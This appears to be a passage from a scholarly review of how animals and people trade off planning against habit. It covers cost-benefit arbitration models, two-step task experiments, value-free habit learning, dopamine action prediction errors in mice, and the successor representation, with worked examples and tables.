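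The rule is meant to maximise reward, but it reproduces the overtrained rat's mistake because it uses stored values to decide whether those values need checking. In the worked example, suppose B is worth 7 or 9 and the food from A has just become poisonous. The stored value of A is still 10, so the learner calculates that planning has zero benefit and relies on the outdated value.

The mistake is temporary. No food arrives during the test, so the average reward rate falls and the simulated rat loses less reward by taking time to plan. The stored values of the two actions also become closer again. Eventually the value of perfect information exceeds the reward lost by planning, and the rat starts planning again. The model thus predicts that an overtrained animal will become slower to choose some time after devaluation, whereas a moderately trained animal will take as long as before.

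If two actions earn equally good foods, their values stay close however long training lasts, so the model continues to plan. This prediction matches the result of an experiment in which rats could choose between two levers, one for food pellets and the other for sugar solution, and stayed sensitive to devaluation after extensive training. The reliability rule also explains that result, but the two rules make different predictions in other cases.

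| Situation after extensive training | Reliability rule | Value-of-information rule |
|---|---|---|
| One action, one food | habit | habit |
| Two actions available together, same food | habit or planning | planning |
| Two actions available together, different foods of equal value | planning | planning |
| Two actions available together, different foods of clearly different value | planning | habit |

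Experiments on rats supported the predictions in the first and third rows, where the rules agree. Keramati and colleagues knew of no test of the other two. The last row offers the cleaner comparison, because an experimenter could improve one of the foods and keep everything else the same.

### Pauses at choice points and reaction times

A rat in a T-shaped maze often stops where the paths divide and turns its head towards one arm and then the other before moving on. Psychologists have studied this behaviour since the 1930s and call it vicarious trial and error. Keramati and colleagues take the pause as a sign of planning and its disappearance as a sign of the shift to habit. They cite several studies in which rats did this much less after long training.

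The decline in pausing is a problem for the original reliability rule. Under that rule, both controllers estimate every value before the brain compares them, so the search continues after habit has taken over, and choices should take as long as before. But any theory in which practice ends planning would predict shorter pauses. The cost-benefit rule would gain specific support only if rats kept pausing when the two arms were about equally good, or paused less when rewards were plentiful.

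The model also reproduces two findings about human reaction times. In an experiment by Pessiglione and colleagues, people learned by trial and error whether to touch the screen or hold back when each of two images appeared. The correct responses then switched without warning. People took longer to start responding while they were learning the rule than once they knew it, and slowed down again after the switch. In the model, a few surprising results widen the stored distributions, which makes planning worthwhile again.

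Hesitation might produce the same delays without planning, if people take longer to choose between stored values that are close together. Keramati and colleagues reply that general hesitation should also have slowed the movement itself, but the time people took to complete it stayed constant. This only partly answers the objection, because people could finish choosing between stored values before they begin to move. Slower responses also don't reliably indicate better control. *High stakes slow responding, but do not help overcome Pavlovian biases* reports that people took longer to respond when more was at stake, but were no better at overcoming their automatic tendency to act for rewards and freeze at threats.

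The second finding, Hick's law, is that reaction time grows with the logarithm of the number of alternatives, so going from four to eight alternatives adds about as much time as going from two to four. The effect disappears with enough practice. The model also responds more slowly when there are more alternatives, until practice removes the difference, but its reaction times grow linearly, so going from four to eight adds twice as much time as going from two to four. The model explains accuracy better than it explains reaction times. People in these experiments respond correctly from the start because they have been told the rules, which a planner, unlike a learner with only stored values, can use immediately.

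Keramati and colleagues suggest that the background level of dopamine signals the average reward rate. More dopamine would then signal that more reward is forgone during time spent planning, and so reduce planning. But in *Dopamine Enhances Model-Based over Model-Free Choice Behavior*, Wunderlich, Smittenaar and Dolan (2012) found that people planned more after taking a drug that raises dopamine. This counts against Keramati and colleagues' account of how the brain carries out the rule, but it does not refute the rule itself, because the drug may have helped planning in some other way.

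### Deciding whether to think also takes thought

Working out whether planning is worthwhile may itself take up the time that the brain was trying to save. Keramati and colleagues answer that the calculation is short. Their model already has the mean and variance of each stored value, and a formula uses them to calculate the value of perfect information without a search. The more demanding updating happens after the choice, so it doesn't delay the response. The model estimates how long planning will take from the average duration of its past searches.

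In *Planning Complexity Registers as a Cost in Metacontrol*, Kool, Gershman and Cushman (2018) consider the general problem of deciding whether to plan. A brain that simulated its own planning to find out how hard it would be would already have done much of the planning, and it would need a further calculation to decide whether the simulation was worthwhile. They suggest that the brain could instead store an estimate of the effort and reward each way of choosing usually involves, or judge effort from simple cues. This stops the regress, but the decision whether to plan then becomes a stored answer too, and it can go out of date. A person may think too little in a new situation because thinking brought too little benefit in an old one.

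### Planning with imperfect information

The rule assumes that planning reveals the true value of an action. In the worked example, suppose the planner is right about B only 90% of the time. When it concludes that B is worth 12, the expected value of B is 0.9 × 12 + 0.1 × 4 = 11.2, which is 1.2 more than A. The planner reaches this conclusion half the time, so planning is worth 0.6 instead of 1. If the planner is right 75% of the time, the expected value of B after the same conclusion is 10, equal to A, so planning is worth nothing.

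Keramati and colleagues accept that the assumption fails early in a new task. The stored values are then very uncertain, so the rule selects planning, but the learner knows nothing it could plan with and would do better to spend the time trying an action at random. They argue that this stage is short, because animals can learn much by looking around and people can learn from instructions. In devaluation experiments, the animal has usually had a chance to find out what the food is now worth. But even their own simulated planner has imperfect information, because it looks three steps ahead and then relies on stored values.

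More seriously, nothing the planner learns can directly affect whether the learner plans. If someone told a well-practised person that the food from A was poisonous, the stored value of A would still be 10, and the rule would still give planning no value. Yet people usually change their behaviour after such a warning. Keramati and colleagues acknowledge that their model does not explain how instructions can override a habit.

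They also propose an experiment that could refute this part of the model. A rat learns, with moderate training, to find food in one arm of a T-maze. The experimenter then places the rat directly in that arm a few times and delivers food at random or not at all. This makes the planner less certain about the arm but doesn't change the stored values at the junction. The rat then starts from the opposite side, so that reaching the same arm requires the opposite turn. The model predicts that it will still go to that arm. If it repeated its old turn instead, the planner's uncertainty would have affected which system took control, as Daw and colleagues suppose.

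### The two-step task

Testing whether people weigh the time and effort of planning against its benefits requires a measure of how much they plan. Most researchers have used the two-step task, which Daw, Gershman and colleagues introduced in *Model-Based Influences on Humans' Choices and Striatal Prediction Errors* (2011). In a popular version, a person chooses between two spaceships. One flies to a red planet 70% of the time and to a purple planet 30%, and the other does the reverse. On each planet the person chooses between two aliens. Each alien's chance of giving a reward drifts slowly and independently between 25% and 75%.

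The informative trials are the ones where the spaceship goes to the less likely planet. Suppose the ship that usually flies to the red planet goes to the purple one, and an alien there gives a reward. A model-free learner takes the same ship again because that choice was rewarded. A planner switches because the other ship is more likely to go to the purple planet. If the alien gives no reward, the model-free learner tends to switch and the planner tends to stay.

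People show some of both patterns. Researchers summarise the mixture with a weight *w*:

Q(ship) = w × planned value + (1 − w) × stored value

The value of *w* ranges from 0, for pure reliance on stored values, to 1, for pure planning. *Competition and Cooperation Between Multiple Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Kool, Cushman and Gershman, 2018) describes an experiment by Otto and colleagues in which people had to remember two numbers during some trials. On those trials, they showed almost no sign of planning. This shows that planning competes with other uses of working memory. But people may have been unable to plan while remembering the numbers, rather than choosing to save the effort.

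### Why planning barely paid

A cost-benefit theory predicts that people will plan more when planning brings more reward, but in the original two-step task it brings almost no extra reward. Kool, Cushman and Gershman (2016), in *When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?*, simulated learners with different values of *w*, learning rates and amounts of randomness in their choices. Learners that planned more received about the same reward as those that planned less, whatever their learning rate and randomness.

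Suppose the best alien on the red planet gives a reward 60% of the time and the best alien on the purple planet 45% of the time. Choosing the ship that goes to the red planet 70% of the time brings an average of 0.7 × 0.60 + 0.3 × 0.45 = 0.555 rewards per trial, and choosing the other ship brings 0.495. Always choosing the better ship rather than the worse one would therefore bring only six more rewards in 100 trials. A model-free learner already chooses the better ship some of the time, so the benefit of planning is even smaller.

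Kool and colleagues identified five features that reduce the benefit of planning. The aliens' chances of giving a reward fall within a narrow range, differing by about one in six on average. These chances change slowly enough for stored values to keep up. The ships often fly to the wrong planet. Because each planet has two aliens, both planets are likely to have a good one. A single win or loss is weak evidence of an alien's true chance of giving a reward, so even a planner works from poor estimates.

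In the simulations, changing one of these features made little difference, but changing all five made the relationship between planning and earnings about 230 times stronger. That factor is so large partly because the original relationship was close to zero.

The redesigned task has two starting screens, each with its own pair of ships. On each screen, one ship always flies to the red planet and the other to the purple planet. Each planet has one alien, which gives between −4 and 5 points, and this amount changes quickly. If the red planet's alien suddenly gives many points, a planner knows that one ship on each screen leads there. A model-free learner updates only its estimate of the value of the ship it just took, and has to learn about the ship on the other screen separately.

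Kool and colleagues analysed 381 people, each of whom did one of the two tasks.

| | Original task | Redesigned task |
|---|---|---|
| Median *w* | 0.27 | 0.48 |
| Correlation between *w* and earnings, adjusted for chance | 0.10 (not significant) | 0.55 |
| Predicted reward per trial at *w* = 0 | 0.52 | 0.58 |
| Predicted reward per trial at *w* = 1 | 0.525 | 1.25 |

In the redesigned task, pure planning earned slightly more than twice as much as pure reliance on stored values. People also planned more, as a cost-benefit theory predicts. But the tasks differ in many other ways, so the greater reward for planning may not be the reason. Kool and colleagues point out that people might instead plan more because the ships are predictable or because they can lose points.

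### Raising the stakes

Kool, Gershman and Cushman (2017), in *Cost-Benefit Arbitration Between Multiple Reinforcement-Learning Systems*, made a tighter comparison by changing the stakes within a task. On some trials, a signal indicated that points would be multiplied by five. People planned more on these trials in the redesigned task, where planning improves accuracy, but not in the original task, where it makes no difference to accuracy. If larger rewards simply made people try harder, they should have planned more in both tasks.

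The rule of Keramati and colleagues gives the same prediction for occasional high stakes. Multiplying both values in the worked example by five raises the value of knowing about B from 1 to 5. The average reward rate, which reflects all trials, rises much less, so planning becomes more attractive. If every trial paid five times as much, the reward rate would also rise fivefold and the rule's prediction would not change. If people instead avoid planning because of a fixed dislike of mental effort, larger rewards should outweigh that dislike even when every trial pays more. An experiment that raised the stakes on all trials for one group could separate the effect of planning time from the effect of mental effort.

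### Making planning harder

The 2018 study of planning complexity varied the effort of planning instead of the reward. On easy trials, people chose one of three spaceships, each of which led to a different planet. On hard trials, they first chose between two space stations and then between the two ships at the chosen station. Each station's ships could reach only two of the three planets, though the two stations on offer together always covered all three. Choosing the right station therefore required planning one step further ahead.

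The analysis of the first experiment included 98 people. Their average *w* was 0.70 on easy trials and 0.50 at the first choice of hard trials. It rose to 0.71 at the second choice, when only one step was left to plan. People therefore planned less when planning was most complicated.

Participants might have wanted to plan but found it too difficult. In a second experiment, Kool and colleagues gave 102 people more training and ten seconds for each choice instead of two. On 12 special trials, they announced that one planet held a diamond worth 200 points and that the other planets held nothing. Participants chose the correct first step on 92% of the easy special trials and 88% of the hard ones. The average *w* on ordinary trials was again lower at the start of hard trials (0.69) than on easy trials (0.82). The difference remained among the 54 people who made no mistakes on the special trials.

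This makes inability a less likely explanation but does not rule it out. On a diamond trial, a person knows which planet to visit and only has to find the route. They also have to remember how rewarding each planet has recently been and compare the planets while finding the route on an ordinary trial, so someone could do perfectly on diamond trials and still struggle on ordinary ones.

A third experiment made the wait for the reward the same on easy and hard trials. It also used rewards for which planning brought no advantage, so a smaller benefit at the first choice could not explain the result. People still planned less at the start of hard trials. A fourth experiment combined these rewards with the special trials and found the same. At the three kinds of choice, *w* was 0.11 to 0.21 lower than in the second experiment, where planning increased rewards. But the average *w* in the last two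 experiments was still between 0.55 and 0.59. Because planning brought no extra reward, a person who accurately weighed its benefits against the effort should have planned very little. Participants may have carried over a belief from everyday life that planning is worthwhile.

The experiments also suggest that time is not the only thing that discourages planning. In the first and third, each choice had a fixed period, and the chosen ship stayed on the screen until the period ended, so answering quickly did not bring the reward any sooner. A learner that followed the rule of Keramati and colleagues should therefore have planned on both easy and hard trials. The reluctance to plan on hard trials is easier to explain if mental effort is itself unpleasant or uses resources that are better kept free. Keramati and colleagues allow for this possibility and suggest counting the energy that planning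 uses as well as the time it takes.

### Learning how much to plan

If the brain stores an estimate of how worthwhile planning is, people should learn to plan more in some environments than in others. Held, Lesage and colleagues (2025), in *When models matter*, tested this with 140 students and a version of the redesigned task. For the first 125 trials, the starting screen stayed the same from one trial to the next 80% of the time for one group, and changed 80% of the time for the other. Repeating a ship that has just brought a good reward is usually good enough when the screen stays the same, but when it changes, a person does better by working out which of the new ships goes to the same planet.

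Both groups then did another 125 trials in which the screen changed half the time. The students who had experienced frequent changes planned more than the others, by 0.4 standard deviations. Nobody had told the students how often the screen would change, and their points did not affect what they received for taking part. Because the second phase was the same for everyone, the difference must have come from what they had learned in the first.

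The students may have learned that planning increases earnings, although the benefit was small even in the environment meant to reward it. In simulations of that environment, differences in *w* accounted for only about 3% of the variation in earnings. Frequent changes also give students more practice in matching a ship on one screen to its partner on the other. This practice may have made planning easier, without the students having estimated its value. To separate these explanations, an experimenter could give both groups the same practice in matching ships and change only how much a correct match earns.

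### When a planner looks like a creature of habit

Feher da Silva and Hare (2020), in *Humans Primarily Use Model-Based Inference in the Two-Stage Task*, question whether the usual measure separates planning from stored values. They show that someone who always plans but misunderstands the task can appear to use both. For example, a person might believe that one spaceship is lucky and improves the chance of a reward wherever it lands. After a reward on the less likely planet, that person has reason to take the ship again, as a model-free learner would. If the same person also pays attention to which ship usually goes where, the analysis will produce a *w* between 0 and 1.

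Feher da Silva and Hare found that many participants misunderstood the task in important ways. When they gave people more detailed instructions, most choices fitted planning, with little if any sign of simple model-free learning. The second complexity experiment is consistent with this, since *w* rose when people had more training, although they also had more time to choose.

The redesigned task partly addresses this objection. Its ships always go to the same planet, which leaves less to misunderstand, and Kool and colleagues still found that a mixture described people's choices better than either planning or stored values alone. But their model of planning did not include forgetting which ship went where. Participants had to keep track of four ships and two aliens, and Kool and colleagues suspect that they forgot some of what they had learned while a pair of ships was off the screen. A person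 who planned but forgot in this way would fail to use a reward from one pair of ships when choosing between the other pair, and so would look partly model-free.

The diamond trials provide another reply, because people who knew all the routes still planned less when the route was longer. Misunderstanding the routes can't explain that result, though mistaken beliefs about the rewards might. The effect of stakes is harder to explain by misunderstanding alone. The same person would bring the same mistaken beliefs to high-stakes and low-stakes trials, yet people's choices came closer to correct planning when more was at stake. They may have been switching between a careful plan and a rougher one, without using stored values. They would still be saving mental effort, but by using a simpler model of the task, and a low *w* would then be poor evidence of habit.

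## The view that habits store actions, not values

Both theories of arbitration described so far treat a habit as a stored value that has taken over from planning. Miller, Shenhav and Ludvig (2019), in *Habits without Values*, reject that assumption. In their account, a habit is a link between a situation and an action, and it grows stronger each time the learner repeats the action there, by the same amount whatever the outcome. Older stimulus–response theories had a similar link, but only rewarded actions strengthened it.

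### A learning rule without reward

The learner keeps a habit strength H(s,a), between 0 and 1, for each action in each situation. After every choice, it updates the strengths of all the actions available there:

H(s,a) ← H(s,a) + α_H [ c(a) − H(s,a) ]

The term c(a) is 1 for the action the learner has just taken and 0 for the others, and α_H is a learning rate. Like Q-learning, the rule corrects a fraction of an error. In Q-learning, that error is the difference between the reward and what the learner expected to receive. This rule does not include reward, and its error is the difference between what the learner did and what it usually does.

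If the learner at the junction starts with no habit and α_H = 0.1, its habit strength for turning left is 0.65 after ten left turns and 0.995 after fifty. If the pellets behind lever A then become worthless, the habit learner's next left turn still produces an error of 1 − 0.995 = +0.005, which slightly strengthens the habit. The model-free learner gave up after two wasted trips, but a learner guided by habit strength alone would keep turning left indefinitely.

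This explains why habits persist after devaluation. It also explains why they persist when food arrives whether or not the animal presses, because the rule does not depend on what causes the food. *Habits without values* uses the same idea to explain why people and animals tend to repeat earlier choices in tasks where they choose many times. Modellers usually include this tendency only to correct for it, but the paper attributes it to the habit system.

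A learner should fail a devaluation test whether its habits store values or actions. The two views make different predictions once the learner experiences the bad outcome as a result of its own action. A stored value should then fall, but a stored action should not weaken until the learner starts doing something else.

Another argument comes from anatomy. In *Re-aligning models of habitual and goal-directed decision-making*, Miller, Ludvig and colleagues point out that damage to different brain areas separates habits from goal-directed behaviour fairly cleanly, but that brain signals for planned and model-free values largely overlap, mostly in areas associated with goal-directed behaviour. They therefore suggest that planning and model-free learning belong to a single system that uses values, and that habits belong to another that does not.

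### Something else has to choose first

The repetition rule cannot find good actions on its own. If a new learner happens to turn right on its first trip, its habit of turning right grows and makes another right turn more likely, even if the right-hand path leads to a shock. Another system has to select good actions often enough for repetition to preserve them.

The habit system in this account counts every past action, including those that the goal-directed system chose. If the goal-directed system repeatedly chooses to turn left for good reasons, the habit system learns to turn left without storing the reasons. Haith and Krakauer similarly propose that practice stores finished calculations, though here the habit stores only the action.

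The same dependence makes habits slow to reverse. In one simulation, action A earned a reward half the time and action B never did, until the two swapped after 1,000 trials. The goal-directed system soon valued B more highly, but the habit system began to favour B only much later, after the learner had been choosing it consistently. At the junction, with a habit of 0.995 for turning left, the planner would have to make seven right turns in a row before the right-hand habit was the stronger.

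The model gives the goal-directed system more weight when reward depends strongly on which action the learner takes, and gives the habit system more weight as habits strengthen. The goal-directed system should therefore lose influence sooner on interval schedules than on ratio schedules, a difference that the reliability rule, as first simulated, did not explain. If control depended on repetition alone, habits should take over sooner on ratio schedules, because animals tend to press faster on them.

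Extra practice did not create habits in the snack experiments in New York and Amsterdam, which is a problem for the account. A defender can answer that the habit formed but the goal-directed system overrode it. That would fit the finding that people make old responses under time pressure. But if the goal-directed system can hide habits this way, ordinary devaluation tests in people are nearly useless as evidence either way.

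*Hierarchical Action Control* raises a different objection, based on rats that learned two sequences of actions. The individual actions seemed habitual, since neither devaluing the food nor breaking the link between action and food affected them. But the rats less often performed the sequence that led to the devalued food. If a practised sequence is a habit, this habit depended on the value of its outcome. Miller and colleagues could reply that the goal-directed system chose between whole sequences and left the individual steps to habit. That would preserve their account, but it would explain less of what the rats did.

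### A prediction error for actions

The term in brackets in the repetition rule is an action prediction error, the difference between the action taken and how strongly past behaviour predicted it. If the brain uses such a signal for learning, the signal should be large when an action is new in a situation, fade with practice, and not depend on reward. Greenstreet, Martinez Vergara and colleagues (2025), in *Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal*, looked for this signal in mice.

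A thirsty mouse poked its nose into a central port and heard a burst of overlapping tones. If most of them were low, it had to go to one side port for water, and if most were high, to the other. The researchers studied the tail of the striatum, the rear end of the structure whose other parts feature in the rat experiments on habit. Temporarily silencing the tail made trained mice choose less accurately. Silencing the dorsomedial striatum, which rats need for goal-directed behaviour, did not reduce their accuracy.

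The tail of the striatum also mattered for learning. Eleven mice that had this region destroyed before training learned more slowly than ten control mice and reached lower accuracy. Removing only the dopamine neurons that supply the region caused similar deficits without slowing the animals' movements. A drug that blocks a receptor involved in changing connections between neurons impaired learning when mice received it during training, but did not affect mice that already knew the task.

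The researchers then recorded dopamine during the task. In the ventral striatum, lower and further forward, it responded strongly to reward. In the tail it rose when the mouse moved towards the side opposite the recorded hemisphere, and showed little response to the outcome or the sound. Several results suggest that this was a prediction error as well as a response to movement:

- The signal shrank as the mice learned the task, and changes in their speed and turning angle did not account for the decline.
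- It was smaller if the mouse had made the same choice the last time it heard the same sound.
- It grew again when white noise replaced a familiar sound, so that the mouse made a familiar movement in an unfamiliar situation. The noise alone produced no significant response in mice that were exploring freely.
- It did not change significantly when the reward was larger or smaller than expected, or when the expected value of an action changed.

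The signal is called "value-free" because of the last result. Finding no difference in a few mice is weak evidence by itself, but the same changes in reward did alter the signal in the ventral striatum.

To test whether the signal drives learning, the researchers used light to release dopamine in one hemisphere's tail as mice made their choice, on trials where the sound favoured the opposite side. Over the session, the mice became biased towards that side. They were no more likely to choose it on the stimulated trials, so the dopamine was changing what they learned rather than directly causing a movement. Releasing it when the outcome arrived had no effect, and mice did not come to prefer or avoid places where they received it, which they might have done if it felt rewarding or unpleasant. After a larger natural burst of dopamine in the tail, a mouse was also more likely to repeat its choice,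 and its next path resembled the last one more closely.

Greenstreet and colleagues also simulated the two kinds of learning. A learner with only action prediction errors never improved, because it began by choosing at random and continued to do so. A learner with only reward prediction errors mastered the task, and one with both learned faster, but only after it had begun to favour the correct side. Silencing cells in the tail of the striatum made little difference to the mice early in training, and its effect began to grow consistently after they were choosing correctly about 65% of the time. In the simulation, control passed fully to the repetition system only when the researchers assumed that the links learned from reward fade once rewards stop being surprising.

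These results don't show that the signal is necessary for habits as devaluation tests define them. The experiments measured how well mice learned and performed, but did not test whether a trained mouse would keep visiting a port after it no longer wanted the water. Greenstreet and colleagues connect their signal to devaluation through models like Miller's, in which links learned this way would be insensitive to the outcome. The classic lesion results also come from a different area, the dorsolateral striatum. Movement-related dopamine there may carry the same kind of error, but when the researchers recorded from the rear of that area, just in front of the tail of the striatum, they found responses to reward.

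A direct test would remove dopamine from the tail of the striatum, train the mice long enough to make intact animals insensitive to devaluation, and then devalue the reward. If the treated mice stopped responding while intact mice continued, the signal would be necessary for that habit.

### Mistakes that people stop avoiding

In people, much of what looks like slow learning from reward may come from working memory and habit instead. Collins (2025), in *A habit and working memory model as an alternative account*, analysed seven datasets covering 594 people. In the main task, participants saw pictures one at a time and learned by trial and error which of three keys was correct for each. A block contained between two and six pictures, and each picture appeared 10 to 15 times. Working memory, which holds a small amount of information in mind at once, can easily handle two pictures but not six.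 Learning with six pictures should therefore depend more on a slower process.

Every picture had two wrong keys. When a participant pressed one, Collins counted how often that person had already pressed it and how often they had pressed the other. Someone who learns from negative feedback should mostly avoid the wrong key they have tried more often. People did this when there were few pictures, but with six pictures the tendency disappeared in four of the five datasets that included blocks of that size. In two of the datasets, when people made errors late in the larger blocks, they pressed the wrong key they had already pressed more often. They were still learning the correct keys, so random guessing could not explain the pattern.

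A model that combined working memory with model-free learning failed to reproduce this, even when its model-free part ignored negative feedback. Working memory still has some influence with six pictures, and it would have steered people away from their old mistakes. The best-fitting model offset this influence with a slow part that treated "incorrect" as if it were "correct", so pressing a wrong key strengthened the link between the picture and that key.

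The slow process in Collins's model is close but not identical to the rule of Miller and colleagues. It strengthens the link after both correct and incorrect answers, though the step can be smaller after an incorrect one.

Feedback in the main task was always correct, so people had little need to average rewards over many trials. Collins therefore included a dataset of 34 people whose feedback was correct either 92% or 77% of the time, and the model with memory and repetition fitted best there too. These results do not rule out value learning, because a model that combined it with memory and repetition could also reproduce the pattern of errors, though it fitted somewhat worse. Collins accepts that value learning might contribute more in other tasks.

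### How repetition can imitate value learning

Models of value learning can describe human choices well even if the slow process ignores whether an answer was right, because a memory for recent outcomes influences which actions people repeat.

Suppose option A wins 80% of the time and option B 20%. A learner who remembers only the last trial could follow a simple rule, which is to repeat the last choice after a win and switch after a loss. This rule selects A on 80% of trials, because a last choice of A won with probability 0.8 and a last choice of B lost with probability 0.8. Now suppose the learner uses this memory rule for half the choices and habit for the other half, where habit picks each option as often as the learner has recently chosen it.

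| Stage | Memory picks A | Habit picks A | Overall choice of A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 80% | 50% | 65% |
| Habit has caught up with 65% | 80% | 65% | 72.5% |
| Habit has caught up with 72.5% | 80% | 72.5% | 76.25% |
| Eventually | 80% | 80% | 80% |

The habit strengths settle at 0.8 for A and 0.2 for B. These equal the options' probabilities of reward, even though the habit system does not track reward. If the options were rewarded 60% and 40% of the time, the strengths would settle at 0.6 and 0.4. A researcher who saw only the choices could easily conclude that the learner had stored the value of each option.

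Collins's own simulations of a choice between two options gave a similar result. When the repetition system worked alone, it performed at chance, whatever the rewards. When working memory supplied half the influence on choices, the repetition system learned to favour the better option, and the preference was stronger when that option was rewarded more reliably. Tasks with two options can hardly show whether habits store actions or values, because avoiding one option means choosing the other. The third key in the main task made it possible to see which mistakes people repeated.

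### Rewards that teach people the wrong thing

In *Automatic value learning results in counterproductive human behavior*, Ben-Artzi, Pereg and colleagues (2026) found that people learn to associate reward with a feature they know is irrelevant, which should not happen if they learn only through working memory and repetition. In the first experiment, 504 people chose between two coloured options, drawn from a set of four, to win coins. Each colour had its own slowly changing chance of paying. The computer placed the two options on the left and right at random. The researchers told participants that the side did not matter, and participants had to answer every question in a quiz about the rules correctly before they could start.

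The informative trials offered two colours different from the pair just before, so nothing that people had just learned about colour could help them. But the probability that they would choose the same side again was about 4% higher if the previous choice had won a coin than if it had not. A habit that only counts repetitions cannot produce this difference, because choosing the left strengthens the habit of choosing the left by the same amount after a win or a loss. People tended to switch sides on these trials, and reward made them switch less. The researchers still had to include values for the two sides in their model of the choices, even though it also had a separate tendency to repeat or switch regardless of reward.

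People who relied more on the irrelevant feature chose less accurately and earned less. The effect persisted among 158 people who practised on three consecutive days. In a third experiment, the sides predicted reward and the colours did not, but people learned values for the colours. A fourth experiment ruled out the possibility that people had merely associated the coin with whatever appeared beside it.

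Misunderstood instructions are unlikely to have caused the effect. Feher da Silva and Hare had attributed much apparent model-free learning to such misunderstandings. But half of the first experiment used a story about a wizard buying coloured leaves, and the effect appeared with and without the story.

The results are hard to reconcile with the idea that people have no automatic value learning, but they are compatible with most of Collins's account. The effect is small, and the comparison between neighbouring trials shows only that the latest reward had an influence, which could also come from a brief memory of that reward. However, people with less working-memory capacity showed more of the irrelevant learning, so working memory seems to limit the effect rather than produce it. Rewards may change stored values automatically, with memory and repetition usually having more influence on choices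 in Collins's task.

### Whether one number per action is enough

The debate so far assumes that a learner summarises its past with a few numbers, whether values or habit strengths. Eckstein, Summerfield and colleagues tested that assumption on 862 people in *Hybrid neural–cognitive models reveal how memory shapes human reward learning*. Participants chose repeatedly between four keys, each of which gave between 1 and 100 points, and the rewards drifted over 150 trials. The researchers fitted several models to some of the participants, then measured how often each model correctly predicted the other participants' next choices. Random guessing would be right 25% of the time.

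| Model | What it keeps from the past | Choices predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Best standard value model | One value per action, updated by a fixed equation, plus a tendency to repeat or avoid the last action | 60.6% |
| Flexible version of the same model | The same quantities, but neural networks learn how to update them | 60.8% |
| Recurrent neural network | Whatever summary of earlier choices and rewards improves prediction | 68.3% |

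The flexible version could have learned almost any formula for turning a reward and an old value into a new value. It learned one close to the standard equation and predicted no better. A different formula would therefore not make the value models predict as well as the recurrent network. The value models lacked information about the past that one value per action and a record of the last action cannot hold. Eckstein and colleagues conclude that a successful model needs separate memory variables that can represent the past in more detail.

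Simple value updates still describe a good deal, since the standard model achieved about four-fifths of the network's improvement over guessing. Some of the network's remaining lead may have little to do with learning from reward, because a model with a long memory could use someone's early choices to identify what kind of player they are. But the comparison weakens a common argument for stored values, that an equation for updating them fits the data. Such an equation can be the best of its kind and still omit much of what guides people's choices. The result doesn't particularly support stored actions either, because the models that did worse than the network already included a simple form of repetition.

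### Separating stored values from stored actions

Fitting models better to ordinary choices is unlikely to settle whether habits store actions or values, because people choose good options more often, so value and repetition rise together. *Characterizing Human Habits in the Lab* (Nebe, Kretzschmar and colleagues, 2024) separated the two by varying how often people chose an option independently of how much reward it gave. It also included a task with no external rewards. More frequent choice during training led to more habitual behaviour in the test, as the repetition account predicts. However, this measure of habit was largely unrelated to value-based measures, and the researchers found no association with the habits people reported in everyday life.

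A stricter experiment would test a case where the two accounts predict opposite changes. People would learn to respond to a set of pictures with two keys. Only one key would work on each training trial, so the experimenter would control how often people pressed each key. At first, people would press both keys equally often and earn 8 points per press. Then, for twenty more trials with each picture, only the left key would work, and pressing it would earn no points. Finally, both keys would work, and people would have to choose quickly without seeing any points.

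With a learning rate of 0.1 for both rules, the predictions are:

| | Left key before the unpaid trials | Left key after them | Right key after them | Choice in the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stored value | 8 | 1.0 | 8 | right |
| Habit strength | 0.5 | 0.94 | 0.06 | left |

A preference for the left key would be strong evidence for stored actions, since planning and working memory would both favour the right key. A preference for the right key would be harder to interpret, because it could come from stored values or from remembering that the left key no longer brought a reward. Varying the number of pictures, as Collins did, would help separate these explanations, since a preference based on working memory should weaken as the set grew, whereas one based on stored values should persist.

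Repeatedly choosing something can also make people like it more, so before the test the experimenter would need to ask participants how much they value each key. If the unpaid presses had raised their rating of the left key, a preference for it might reflect a value that came from repetition instead of reward.

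## The view that learners store part of the calculation

In all the accounts of habit so far, a learner either works out an answer or looks up a stored one, which may be a value or an action. A learner can also store part of the calculation and do the rest when it has to choose. It might remember which outcome usually follows an action but reassess that outcome's value at each choice. It might plan a few steps ahead and use a stored value for everything beyond them. Or it might do the calculation in idle moments and save the result.

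### Storing what will follow

The successor representation is a table of forecasts. The entry M(s,s′) is the number of visits to state *s′* that the learner can expect if it starts from *s*, with each visit discounted by γ for every step of delay. The learner stores the current rewards separately and combines the two when it needs a value:

V(s) = Σ M(s,s′) r(s′)

The sum runs over all states *s′*. *Reward Bases* gives a short derivation. Let *T* be the table of probabilities of moving from one state to another under the learner's present policy, and *r* the list of rewards. The values are r + γTr + γ²T²r + …, with one term for each step into the future. Factoring out *r* gives (I + γT + γ²T² + …)r, where *I* counts the starting state itself and the sum in brackets is *M*. A planner has to work through this series step by step, while a learner that has stored *M* only has to multiply each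 forecast by a reward and add up the results.

At the junction with two levers, such a learner keeps one forecast for each turn. The food arrives one step after the turn, so the forecast for left is 0.9 for pellets and 0 for sugar water, and the forecast for right is the reverse. With pellets worth 10 and sugar water worth 8, left is worth 9 and right 7.2. If the learner falls ill after eating pellets in another room, it only has to change the value of pellets to 0 to turn right on its next trip.

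Now suppose the pellets are still good but the levers swap foods, so that lever A delivers sugar water and lever B delivers pellets. The experimenter places the learner directly at each lever until it learns which food each one now delivers. Back at the junction, a planner works out that left is now worth 7.2 and right 9, so it turns right. The learner with stored forecasts has corrected them at the levers but not at the junction, because it has not been there since the swap. It still predicts pellets on the left, so it turns left.

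It has to make the trip to correct the forecast. One learning rule uses the same kind of error as Q-learning, with future visits in place of reward. After a step from *s* to *s′*, the learner updates its forecast for every state *x*:

M(s,x) ← M(s,x) + α [ 1(s = x) + γ M(s′,x) − M(s,x) ]

The term 1(s = x) is 1 if *x* is the state the learner has just left, and 0 otherwise. With α = 0.5, the first left turn after the swap changes the forecast from 0.9 for pellets to 0.45 for each food, and the value of left falls from 9 to 8.1. Two more trips lower it to 7.65 and then about 7.43, and with further trips it approaches 7.2 but never reaches it. The learner still values right at 7.2, so it will keep turning left and never find the pellets on the right unless it sometimes takes the turn that looks worse.

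The example depends on how the learner divides up its world. If the learner treated lever A as a place worth 10, without representing pellets separately, the swap would only change the rewards at two familiar places, and the learner would turn right at once. But it would fail the first test, because nothing would connect its illness with the lever.

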